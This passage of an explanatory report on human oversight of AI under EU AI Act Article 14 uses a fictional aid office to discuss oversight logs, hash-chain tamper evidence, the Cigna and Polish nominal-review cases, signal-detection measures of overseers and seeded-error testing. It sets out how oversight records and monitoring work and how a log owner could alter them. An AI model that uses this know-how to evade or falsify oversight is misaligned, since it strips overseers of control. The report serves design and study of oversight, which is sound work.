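| Display | Screen version 18; payslip beside the calculated income; warning "Only one payslip found for twelve months" | What could the caseworker see? |
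| Reviewer and authority | Caseworker 5; may change any proposal without a countersignature | Who decided, and was she free to disagree? |
| Times | Proposal posted 8:30:00; file opened 14:10:05; decision 14:22:31 | How long can she have spent on it? |
| Room to intervene | Letter and payment order unsent until 18:00; override available | Could she still prevent the harm? |
| Decision | Grant 600 euros a month | Did she accept, change or disregard the proposal? |
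| Reason | "Hotel work June to August only, yearly income 7,200 euros" | Why did she depart from the proposal? |
| Final effect | Letter and order for 600 euros sent at 18:00; bank confirmation at 18:04 | What happened to the family? |

Most of these fields also appear in AESIA's guide, which recommends logging the model version, the input, the output, the user and the time of each action. For a system that helps choose employees for promotion, the guide adds the assessors' notes, the final decision and the justification. The aid office needs the final effect as a separate field because an override can appear on the screen and never reach the payment file.

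An office's log is most likely to lack the fields for the display and the room to intervene. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) argues that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode a recommendation, but few can show what was on the clinician's screen. Royce Priem points out in a reply that these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can reconstruct them later unless the system captured them. The thread offers no data on how common the gap is, and Phiri promotes a record framework of her own, but the technical point is sound. If the aid system stores the screen version and the values it displayed, and the company keeps the old versions of the software, the company can rebuild the screen without a screenshot of every file.

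The reason field takes the longest to fill in because a person has to write it. Another participant in the thread, Mototsugu Shiraki, would record what the decision was about, what the person wanted to protect, the limits of her authority and how she reached the conclusion. A caseworker with 7.2 minutes per file would spend much of that time typing. To avoid discouraging overrides, the office could ask for one sentence on every override and on a random sample of approvals.

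The logged times give only an upper limit on how long the caseworker studied the file. It was open for 12 minutes and 26 seconds during that visit, but she may have spent ten of those minutes on the phone.

### Detecting changes to the log

A manager who fears an inspection might want to turn a review time of 40 seconds into 12 minutes. In an ordinary database, an administrator can often do this without leaving a trace. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses the same kind of fingerprint as the approvals in the release service, but calculates each one from the entry and the previous fingerprint together:

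*hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Here *eₙ* is the nth entry, *hₙ* is its fingerprint, and *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints. If one day's log has 500 entries and the manager changes entry 200, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches. If he replaces that fingerprint, the one for entry 201 no longer matches, and so on through entry 500.

With full access to the log, the manager can change entry 200 and recalculate all 301 fingerprints from there to the end in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a forum post that points readers to an open-source governance tool, is therefore too optimistic for cases where the log's owner is the person under suspicion when it recommends hash chains as a simple way to make tampering evident without a trusted third party.

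The office therefore needs *checkpoints* that it cannot change. At 18:00 each day, the software signs the latest fingerprint with a secret cryptographic key and sends it to an outside body, such as the city's auditors or a time-stamping service. The signature shows which system issued the checkpoint, and the outside copy preserves its content. An inspector can later recalculate the chain from the stored entries. If the result matches the checkpoint, she can be practically certain that nobody has altered, inserted or removed any of the day's entries since 18:00. The manager could still have rewritten a morning entry at 17:00, so hourly checkpoints would be better. The outside body receives only fingerprints and signatures, not the families' files.

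A hash chain with checkpoints protects false entries as well as true ones. If an official used a colleague's password, the chain preserves the wrong name. If the software logs "payslip displayed" while another window covers the payslip, the chain preserves that entry too. The ISO/IEC draft describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data are accurate, complete and free of tampering, but the chain addresses only tampering.

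Checking whether a log is complete requires comparing it with something outside the log. Suppose the bank carried out 7,012 new payment orders in a month, but the log contains only 7,000. Somebody then has to explain the other 12, which an accountant may have entered by hand. This comparison works for payments because the bank keeps its own records, but not for a phone call in which a manager told a caseworker to stop overriding proposals.

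### Machine-readable evidence

Auditors could compare systems more easily if providers recorded their tests in a common format. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. NIST, the US standards institute, developed it for cybersecurity, and the US government's FedRAMP programme requires it when authorising cloud services. An OSCAL file can list conditions to check, called controls, and the results of those checks. The researchers add 16 properties for AI, including the metric, the threshold and its justification, the related risk, and whether a failure should lead to a log entry, a warning or a halt.

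The software runs while a model is being trained or used. It checks the controls, calculates fingerprints of the data and the model, lists the program libraries, and opens a task for every failed control. Engineers therefore no longer have to assemble this evidence by hand months later.

The researchers tried their software on two systems. The first, a credit-scoring model based on 1,000 records from a public German data set, had five controls. Four passed, but the control for age failed because the ratio between age groups was 0.286 and the policy required more than 0.50. The researchers then reweighted the training data to reduce the difference between women and men. This did not address the difference between age groups, so the task stayed open. The second system marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results across patient groups, but the paper does not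 report their values.

The credit test also shows a limit of the format. The paper's table gives the ratio between women and men as 0.818, just above the required threshold of 0.80, but the text gives 0.787, which is below the threshold. The software checks its output files against NIST's official schema, but this checks only a file's structure, so a file with either number would pass.

Neither test includes a control for human oversight. The paper links the halt setting to Article 14(4)(e), but a program that stops itself when a metric fails does not let an overseer stop anything. OSCAL could still express parts of the duty. One control could require that, in a test, 100 per cent of letters and payment orders match the caseworker's entry. Another could limit each caseworker to 37 applications a day. Checking the second requires data from the running office, and the researchers leave monitoring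 after release to a separate system they have not built.

An inspector would have to judge competence or real authority herself. OSCAL can store her verdict because the added properties allow manual evaluation, but it can't improve the verdict. The proposal also needs independent testing, because Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.

### Two cases of nominal review

Records much simpler than the one in the table have exposed reviews that were mostly nominal. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on the health insurer Cigna. Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system let its doctors reject certain claims in bulk. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on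 each, a figure that ProPublica took from internal spreadsheets. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's description of the work: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time reading files properly, at four minutes each, they would have read only 1,500, or half a per cent. If the spreadsheets are right, nobody can have read the great majority. The aid office's eight caseworkers have 2,400 hours in two months for 20,000 applications, an average of 7.2 minutes each.

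Cigna said it created the system to speed up the approval of certain routine claims. No court has yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action to proceed but dismissed the six named plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A joint filing of 24 August 2026 in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) shows that the parties were still gathering evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties had agreed to question its witnesses only once for both this case and a second class action about PxDx.

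In Poland, the record of how often clerks changed the software's results was revealing. From 2014, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Polish researchers suggested that clerks lacked time, feared their superiors or trusted the computer to be objective. The Constitutional Tribunal objected to the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

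The Polish override rate is weaker evidence of careless review than Cigna's review times. A clerk who reads every file carefully will also change few profiles if nearly all of them are right, so an override rate means little without some knowledge of the errors in the profiles. Very short review times can rule out a careful review, though long ones don't prove that one took place.

### Logs that monitor the overseer

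The timing data that exposed hurried reviews can also lead reviewers to hurry. A later ProPublica report, reposted by the doctors' organisation PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed handling times for its medical staff, with four minutes for a request for advance approval of a treatment and four and a half for a decision about a hospital discharge. Doctors complained to a colleague that they could not do the cases well in four minutes.

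The record of case 4471 could serve the same purpose. It shows when caseworker 5 opened the file, how long she took and whether she agreed with the system. A month of such records gives a detailed account of her working days. If her manager ranks caseworkers by speed, she has a reason to hurry. If he punishes short review times instead, she can leave files open while she does something else, and the times lose their value as evidence. The record also contains a family's income and perhaps their reasons for needing help.

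EU data-protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, under the amended Article 2(7) in the Future of Life Institute's text. Under the GDPR, the city needs a legal basis and a stated purpose for the log. It may collect only the data needed for that purpose, may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose, and may not keep them longer than necessary. The caseworkers' consent would be a weak legal basis, because employees can hardly refuse their employer. Where the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, the city must use the company's information about the system to carry it out, under Article 26(9) of the AI Act.

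Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before the workers are "subject to the use" of a high-risk system at work. It is unclear whether this duty applies to a caseworker who operates the system, but the city should inform her anyway because the log covers her. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a provision that allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers further.

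The people whose cases the office decides also have a right of access to their data, and this right can conflict with the caseworkers' privacy. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank customer could learn when and why employees had consulted his data. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and the court or authority took the employees' rights into account.

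The city can reduce the intrusion in several ways without losing the evidence:

- **Events instead of surveillance.** The log records when a caseworker opens a file, displays a document or makes a decision. It doesn't record keystrokes, mouse movements or camera images.
- **Separate identities.** The weekly reviewer sees "caseworker 5". Another official holds the list of names and opens it only for a specific incident, with a staff representative present.
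- **A written limit on use.** The office agrees with its staff not to use the log for speed rankings or routine appraisals.
- **A log of access.** AESIA recommends recording who consulted a record, with what permission, from where and when. This helps staff check whether managers keep to the agreement.
- **Staged deletion.** After the six-month minimum, the office could delete the detailed times if it no longer needs them, and keep the proposal, the decision and the reason until families can no longer challenge the result.

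Deleting an entry would break the hash chain unless the company stores the entries separately and puts only their fingerprints into the chain. The office can then delete an entry and leave its fingerprint in place. Each fingerprint should also cover a random number that the office deletes with the entry. Otherwise, somebody could guess the deleted content by calculating fingerprints for every plausible amount. For staged deletion, the times need their own fingerprint so that the rest of the record can still be verified.

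Pseudonyms protect caseworkers less in a small office. With eight caseworkers, the weekly reviewer may recognise caseworker 5 from her days off or the way she words her reasons. The city could give this review to an office outside the department, but a reviewer there would know less about how the work is done.

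## How is an overseer's performance measured?

According to the aid office's logs, the caseworkers changed or rejected 680 of the 10,000 proposals in a month, an override rate of 6.8 per cent. The logs do not show how many of those 680 proposals were wrong, or how many wrong proposals the caseworkers accepted. To find out, a tester needs cases with known right answers, and a suitable measure for each ability in Article 14(4).

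### A measure for each ability

| Ability | Test in the aid office | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor, point (a) | Caseworkers predict which applications the system will get wrong. The weekly reviewer gets data containing an anomaly. | Share of correct predictions; share of anomalies she reports, and how soon |
| Remain aware of automation bias, point (b) | Caseworkers decide applications before and after they see a proposal. | Share of right decisions they give up for a wrong proposal |
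| Interpret the output, point (c) | Caseworkers explain what a number or warning on the screen means for the family. | Share of correct interpretations |
| Disregard, override or reverse, point (d) | Caseworkers process a mixture of right and wrong proposals. | Detection rate, false override rate, and time until the correction takes effect |
| Stop, point (e) | A tester calls a stop drill on a copy of the system. | Share of successful stops, and time to the safe state |

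For point (a), asking for predictions is a better test than a quiz about the manual, which mostly tests memory. Biewer and colleagues hope that experienced users of their fairness monitor might learn to predict where a system will produce unfair outputs. Similarly, a tester can give a caseworker 20 applications without the system's proposals, tell her that the system got 10 of them wrong, and ask her to pick those 10. Guessing would give her 5 right on average. If she gets 9 right, including the hotel worker's, she has a good idea of the system's limits.

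The clock for timing an intervention should start when the problem first appears on the screen, because the reaction time frame starts then too. Some people never notice the problem, so they have no intervention time to report. If 12 of 20 testers' trials end in an override after 4 minutes on average and the other 8 end in approval, the 4-minute average is misleading unless the 60 per cent override rate is reported with it. Averages also hide rare delays. In ten stop drills, nine might take 2 minutes and one 40, because the only person with the password was at lunch. The average would be 5.8 minutes, even though one drill failed a requirement to stop within 15 minutes.

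An overseer who rightly overrides the system can still make a new mistake. If a caseworker rejects a wrong refusal but enters 60 euros instead of 600, she has detected the error without correcting it. The tester should therefore record separately how often the final decision is right.

### Workload and situation awareness

These results depend on the conditions of the test. If the tester gives caseworkers 12 minutes per file in a quiet room, but their caseload allows only 7.2, the results don't measure how they perform in their actual job. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as collecting evidence until there is enough to justify an intervention, and a caseworker who runs out of time has to decide with less evidence.

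Files per hour is a crude measure of workload because some files are much harder than others. A common supplement is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Researchers can also give people a small second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If they react more slowly, the main task is probably taking more of their attention. The questionnaire is cheap, but employees may adjust their answers if they expect their manager to read them. The second task is harder to fake, though it adds to the workload it measures.

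*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. Biewer and colleagues consider it central to effective oversight. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation at a random moment, hiding the screens and asking the operator questions. In the aid office, the tester could ask the weekly reviewer which district has the most refusals today, whether that is unusual, and what will happen at 18:00 if nobody intervenes. The method suits casework less well than air traffic control, where a controller has to keep the traffic in her head. A reviewer can look up the refusal figures, so the second and third questions are the useful ones.

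### Detection as a statistical problem

The detection rate and the false override rate need the most care. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. They analyse this using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people recognise faint sounds and other uncertain signals. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the same theory to participants checking information that an AI system had extracted, a task similar to reading payslips.

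In the aid office, the signal is a wrong proposal. The caseworker feels some degree of suspicion about each proposal. Wrong proposals arouse more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the levels overlap, because a correct proposal for an unusual family can look odd and a wrong one can look normal. She overrides a proposal when her suspicion passes a certain level, called her *criterion*. If she lowers it, she catches more wrong proposals but also changes more correct ones.

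Two rates describe the result:

- **H, the detection rate,** is the share of wrong proposals that she changes or rejects.
- **F, the false override rate,** is the share of correct proposals that she changes or rejects.

Both rates depend on two things, how well she can tell wrong proposals from correct ones and how readily she intervenes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that separate them:

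*sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2*

The function *z* converts a percentage into the point on the normal distribution, or bell curve, below which that percentage of the distribution lies. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the distribution lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheet programs can calculate *z*.

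Sensitivity is the distance between the overseer's average suspicion of wrong proposals and her average suspicion of correct ones. At 0, she can't tell them apart. The criterion *c* is 0 when she favours neither response, positive when she tends to accept and negative when she tends to override.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each process the same 10,000 applications, with 500 wrong and 9,500 correct proposals:

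| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals overridden | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Correct proposals overridden | 380 of 9,500 | 580 of 9,500 |
| All overrides | 680 (6.8%) | 680 (6.8%) |
| Detection rate H | 60% | 20% |
| False override rate F | 4% | about 6.1% |
| Sensitivity d′ | about 2.0 | about 0.7 |
| Criterion c | about 0.75 | about 1.2 |

For Team A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.0. For Team B, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(6.1%) is −1.55, so d′ is −0.84 + 1.55, or about 0.7. Stanislaw and Todorov also give a formula that converts d′ into how often a team would pick out the wrong proposal if shown one wrong and one correct proposal side by side. Team A would succeed about 92 per cent of the time and Team B about 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

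A manager who looks only at the override rate would consider the teams equally good. A target would make this worse. If the city demanded an override rate of 6.8 per cent, a caseworker could meet it by changing every fifteenth file or so without reading any of them. If her colleagues did the same, together they would override about 34 wrong proposals and 646 correct ones in 10,000 files. Under a maximum rate, caseworkers who have reached the limit may approve proposals they know to be wrong.

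Team A's result is also less impressive than it looks. It misses 200 wrong proposals and changes 380 correct ones. If all 380 changes make the decision wrong, the office issues 580 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if it had approved everything. Correct proposals are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so even a low false override rate produces many mistakes. With a detection rate of 60 per cent, the team reduces the number of wrong decisions only if its false override rate is below about 3.2 per cent.

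This count treats every mistake as equally serious. Many of the 380 unjustified changes may cost the city a few euros, while some of the 200 missed errors leave a family unable to pay rent. The office could also have a colleague check each override before it takes effect. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists adopted a similar routine, first examining all images with a liberal criterion and then re-examining the suspicious ones with a stricter one. If the colleague judges independently and as well as Team A, she confirms 180 of the 300 justified overrides and only 15 of the 380 unjustified ones. That leaves 335 wrong decisions instead of 580. At 12 minutes per file, the second check takes 136 of the office's 1,200 hours, and the office would have to make sure the check doesn't discourage people from overriding.

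### How suspicious should a caseworker be?

A caseworker can change her criterion without getting better at spotting errors. Suppose the city shows Team B a stern warning about automation bias, and the team intervenes more readily until it catches 60 per cent of wrong proposals, the same as Team A. With a sensitivity of 0.7, it would also override about a third of the correct ones, or roughly 3,100 a month. If the city measured only the detection rate, it would count the warning as a success and miss these mistaken overrides.

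The remedy depends on whether the overseer's criterion or sensitivity has changed. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a shift in the criterion, and remedies for this would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined. At the aid office, clearer rules on when to override might help with a criterion problem. A sensitivity problem calls for better evidence or better use of it by the caseworker, for example through a payslip shown next to the calculated income, more time or better training.

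The theory also yields a best criterion, once somebody has decided how bad each mistake is. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false override, the expected harm is lowest at:

*c = ln(19 ÷ k) ÷ d′*

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and 19 is the number of correct proposals for each wrong one. If missing an error is as bad as overriding a correct proposal, the best criterion for a team with Team A's sensitivity is about 1.5, and the team should override only 2.2 per cent of proposals. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the best criterion falls to about 0.3 and the override rate rises to 12.6 per cent. The right override rate for the same people therefore varies almost sixfold depending on how bad the city judges each mistake to be. It would change again if the company released a more accurate model.

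These calculations assume that suspicion follows a bell curve for both groups of proposals and that the two curves have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the second assumption is often doubtful and can't be tested with accept-or-override decisions alone. To check it, the tester can ask caseworkers to rate their suspicion, say from 1 to 6, and calculate H and F for each possible cut-off. This also gives a measure of sensitivity that doesn't assume equal spread.

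In a small test, a caseworker may catch every wrong proposal. If they catch all 14, for example, H is 100 per cent and z(H) is infinite. A common correction subtracts half a case, which gives 13.5 out of 14, or 96 per cent. The tester should also report the raw counts, because the corrected d′ depends partly on the size of the test.

### What counts as an error

A tester has to choose a standard of fairness before calculating H or F for unfair outputs, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out. Suppose a caseworker rejects 30 proposals for seasonal workers as unfair. If fairness requires equal treatment of families with the same yearly income, 20 of the 30 were unfair, so she made 10 false overrides. If it requires similar refusal rates in every district, only 8 were unfair, so she made 22. A test report on fairness should therefore name the standard next to the result.

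Daily work supplies too few known errors to measure an overseer's detection rate precisely. Suppose two experts re-examine a random sample of 500 files without seeing what the caseworkers decided. About 25 of the proposals will be wrong. If the caseworkers caught 15 of those, the detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly lie between 39 and 79 per cent. At 12 minutes per file, each expert would spend 100 hours on the review. Such a sample is still worth taking occasionally because it includes kinds of error that no test designer has thought of.

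### Judgement before and after the proposal

The detection rate does not reveal why a caseworker accepted a wrong proposal. She may have trusted the system against her own better judgement, or she may have made the same mistake herself. To separate these causes, a tester asks her to decide each case alone, shows her the proposal, and then lets her decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes that can follow when the first decision and the proposal differ:

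| First decision | Proposal | She keeps her decision | She adopts the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise them:

*relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)*

*relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)*

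Reliance is *appropriate* to the extent that both scores are high. Someone who always follows the system scores 0 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

Suppose a caseworker decides 100 test applications. In 12 cases she is right at first and the proposal is wrong, and she keeps her decision in 9, so her relative self-reliance is 75 per cent. In 20 cases she is wrong at first and the proposal is right, and she changes her mind in 16, so her relative AI reliance is 80 per cent. In the other 68 cases her first decision matches the proposal, so we can't tell whether she relied on it. But in 8 of those 68, both make the same mistake and she lets the proposal stand. With the 12 above, that makes 20 wrong proposals, of which she catches 9, a detection rate of only 45 per cent. Her reliance is fairly good, but her knowledge of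 seasonal income needs work, and a warning about automation bias would not have helped with those 8 files.

The first ratio comes closest to measuring what point (b) covers, though an overseer can be aware of the bias and still score badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)* compares three ways of classifying the same decisions. When a person corrects her own mistake by following good advice, this is "correct AI reliance" in one classification and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review also finds little research on which classification is valid in which field. A requirement that caseworkers shall "rely appropriately" on the system is therefore too vague to test unless it states which decisions count as appropriate reliance.

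Another measure compares the joint result of person and system with the best they could have achieved. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)*, the benchmark is the best possible combination of the information in the person's own prediction and in the system's recommendation. If the system alone decides 95 of 100 cases correctly, caseworkers alone 90, and the best combination 97, a joint result of 96 captures half of the possible gain over the system. Without the benchmark, 96 might look either excellent or barely better than using the system alone.

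Asking caseworkers to decide before they see the system's proposal changes the work being measured. A caseworker who has just calculated a family's income is better prepared to notice a wrong proposal than one who reads the proposal first. The test could therefore make ordinary oversight look better than it is. To get the same benefit in daily work, the city might adopt the two-step procedure for refusals, but caseworkers would need time to make a full decision on each of those files.

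The same method can test whether caseworkers can still decide cases without the system. Point (d) presupposes this ability, because it lets them choose not to use the system. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two measures for people who check claims with AI help, and both would suit the aid office. The first compares performance with and without the tool at the same moment. A drop without the tool shows how much it currently contributes, not that anyone has lost a skill. The second compares groups who have practised in different ways and later decide new cases without the tool. If new caseworkers who always saw the proposal first got 82 of 100 later cases right, and colleagues who always decided first got 88, the office would have a reason to prefer the second way of training. But with only eight caseworkers, a difference of this size could easily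 be chance.

### Seeded errors

In a *seeded-error test*, the tester inserts known wrong outputs to see whether the overseer notices them. This solves the shortage of known errors because the tester can insert as many as needed. AESIA's forced-error mode does this, but only in test environments, which should contain the same sort of data and cases as daily work. The city can use the mode before the system goes live and later as training.

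Airport security seeds errors during live work. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which threats are artificial. After she decides, she learns that the image was a test and whether she caught it. Over time, the airport builds a detection rate for each screener without taking anyone off the job. It can also estimate false alarms, since real bombs are so rare that nearly all alarms on bags without an added image are false.

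The two methods differ because a missed test item can do more harm in one than in the other. An artificial gun disappears from the screen within seconds, and the passenger's bag can go through the machine again. If a caseworker missed a deliberately wrong refusal, the release service could send it to a real family at 18:00, which is the danger AESIA wants to exclude. The aid office could avoid this by mixing in applications from invented families and programming the release service never to send anything for them. This would still go beyond AESIA's guide, and 59 invented files at 7.2 minutes each would take about 7 hours of working time.

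Seeded files should include correct proposals too, so that the test doesn't reward rejecting everything.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If a caseworker catches every seeded error, the tester still has to rule out luck. Suppose her true detection rate is 80 per cent. The chance that she catches 13 independent errors in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself 13 times, or 5.5 per cent. For 14 errors it is 4.4 per cent. A perfect score on 14 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because anyone with a lower rate would achieve it less than 5 per cent of the time. In general, the test needs the smallest *n* for which:

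*pⁿ ≤ 0.05*

Here *p* is the detection rate that the tester wants to support.

| Detection rate to support | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The same arithmetic applies to false overrides. If a caseworker leaves 59 correct proposals unchanged, the tester can conclude with the same confidence that her false override rate is at most 5 per cent. That is a weak result for the aid office, where 5 per cent would mean 475 unnecessary changes a month.

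Requiring a perfect score on a short test would also fail many good caseworkers. Someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 49 per cent chance of catching 14 out of 14, so if the city treated every miss as a failure, it would send about half of such caseworkers to retraining. The city should treat a single miss as a reason to test further.

The errors must also be *independent*, meaning that catching one doesn't make the next easier to catch. Fourteen versions of the hotel worker's payslip are closer to one test repeated 14 times. A perfect score also covers only the kinds of error in the test, so a test made up of 14 misread payslips wouldn't measure whether the overseer notices miscounted children.

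Pooling the results of all eight caseworkers would save the city time but could hide a weak caseworker. If seven catch every error and the eighth approves every file unread, the office still detects 87.5 per cent of errors, but the families whose files go to the eighth have no protection.

### Realism, rarity and the knowledge of being tested

The difficulty of a test depends on the errors it contains. Anyone will notice a refusal for a family with no income, so a high score on such files predicts little about the hotel worker's case. The tester can make the errors more realistic by copying real ones from past files and changing the names. But the office knows only about the mistakes somebody has found, and families complain far more often about refusals than about overpayments. Past errors are probably easier to spot than undiscovered ones, so a test built from them will overstate the detection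 rate somewhat.

Testing an overseer takes a long time if errors are as rare in the test as in daily work. If 5 per cent of the test files are wrong, as in daily work, a test with 14 errors needs 280 files, which take one caseworker 33.6 hours at 7.2 minutes each. A test with 59 errors needs 1,180 files and nearly 19 working days. The tester could instead make half of the files wrong, so that 14 errors would need only 28 files and less than half a day.

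However, the shorter test changes how people behave. A caseworker who finds an error in every second file soon expects them and lowers her criterion. Suppose she detects 80 per cent of errors in this test with a false override rate of 20 per cent, giving a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of 0. Back at her desk, where errors are rare, her criterion rises to 1. With the same sensitivity, she now detects only 44 per cent of errors. A tester who uses many errors should therefore treat d′ as the main result and estimate the criterion from ordinary work. The resulting estimate is probably still optimistic, because it assumes that her attention does not fade during a long run of correct files.

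People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being tested. If the oversight record shows that caseworkers take 11 minutes per file on the test day and 7 on other days, the test has measured a pace that the office can't sustain. Live seeding reduces this problem because nobody knows which file is the test, provided that staff can't recognize the invented files by odd case numbers or nonexistent bank accounts. The city should tell its staff that such files exist and how it uses the results. Knowing this may keep them more alert all year, but the measured detection rate then applies only while the seeding continues.

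It is unclear how often a test needs repeating. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open whether a system update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. If the company updated the model every month, testing each caseworker on 14 errors at the realistic rate would take more than a fifth of her working time. The office would do better to run the full test once a year and seed a few invented files after each update to test whatever the update changed.

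## What have experiments found about people who oversee AI?

The city has to plan its aid office before it has test results from its own caseworkers, so its designers will look to published experiments to see how many wrong outputs people catch and what helps them catch more. Many of these experiments come from medicine and recruitment, and their results differ so much that the designers' conclusions will depend on which ones they read.

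### Early doubts

In 2022 Ben Green criticised policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. As *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument, the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, and Green saw no empirical evidence that adding a person improves the result. He also objected that the policies let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm. In the aid office, the city could buy a system that misreads payslips and then blame the caseworker who approved the refusal.

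Vaccaro and colleagues later pooled the results of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

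The meta-analysis uses a demanding benchmark. If caseworkers alone decide 90 of 100 applications correctly, the system alone 95 and both together 93, the result counts as a loss, even though the caseworkers do better with the system than without it. This is still the right benchmark for oversight, because a person who is there to reduce the system's errors should leave fewer of them than the system would make alone. A plausible reason for the losses is that someone who is less accurate than the system on average can only help if she recognises the cases in which she is more accurate.

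### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most direct test of Article 14's purpose. It examined whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or to lend money to.

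The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well a person they had chosen did in these tasks. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed the AI's overall grade and its grade for each characteristic. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

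The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. But the grades did change who was chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality. Users followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

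Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the recommendations, but they did not override discriminatory ones more often than others.

According to the researchers' own analysis, personal preferences influenced the professionals' choices about equally with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. The systems therefore neither strengthened nor restrained the professionals' personal biases. The paper's conclusion that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred goes a little further than these results.

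The experiment, in which applicants add up numbers, also differs from real hiring, where recruiters meet applicants and may have to justify a rejection. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. In the experiment, the choice of system affected women's chances more reliably than the people checking it did, which gives the aid office a reason to look for unfair patterns in its system before caseworkers start using it.

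### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

A laboratory experiment in China produced a more encouraging result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged from MRI scans of 200 knees whether a ligament had torn. Each clinician judged all the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least 14 days apart. The order of the two rounds was random. Their accuracy was 87.2 per cent without the AI and 96.4 per cent with it.

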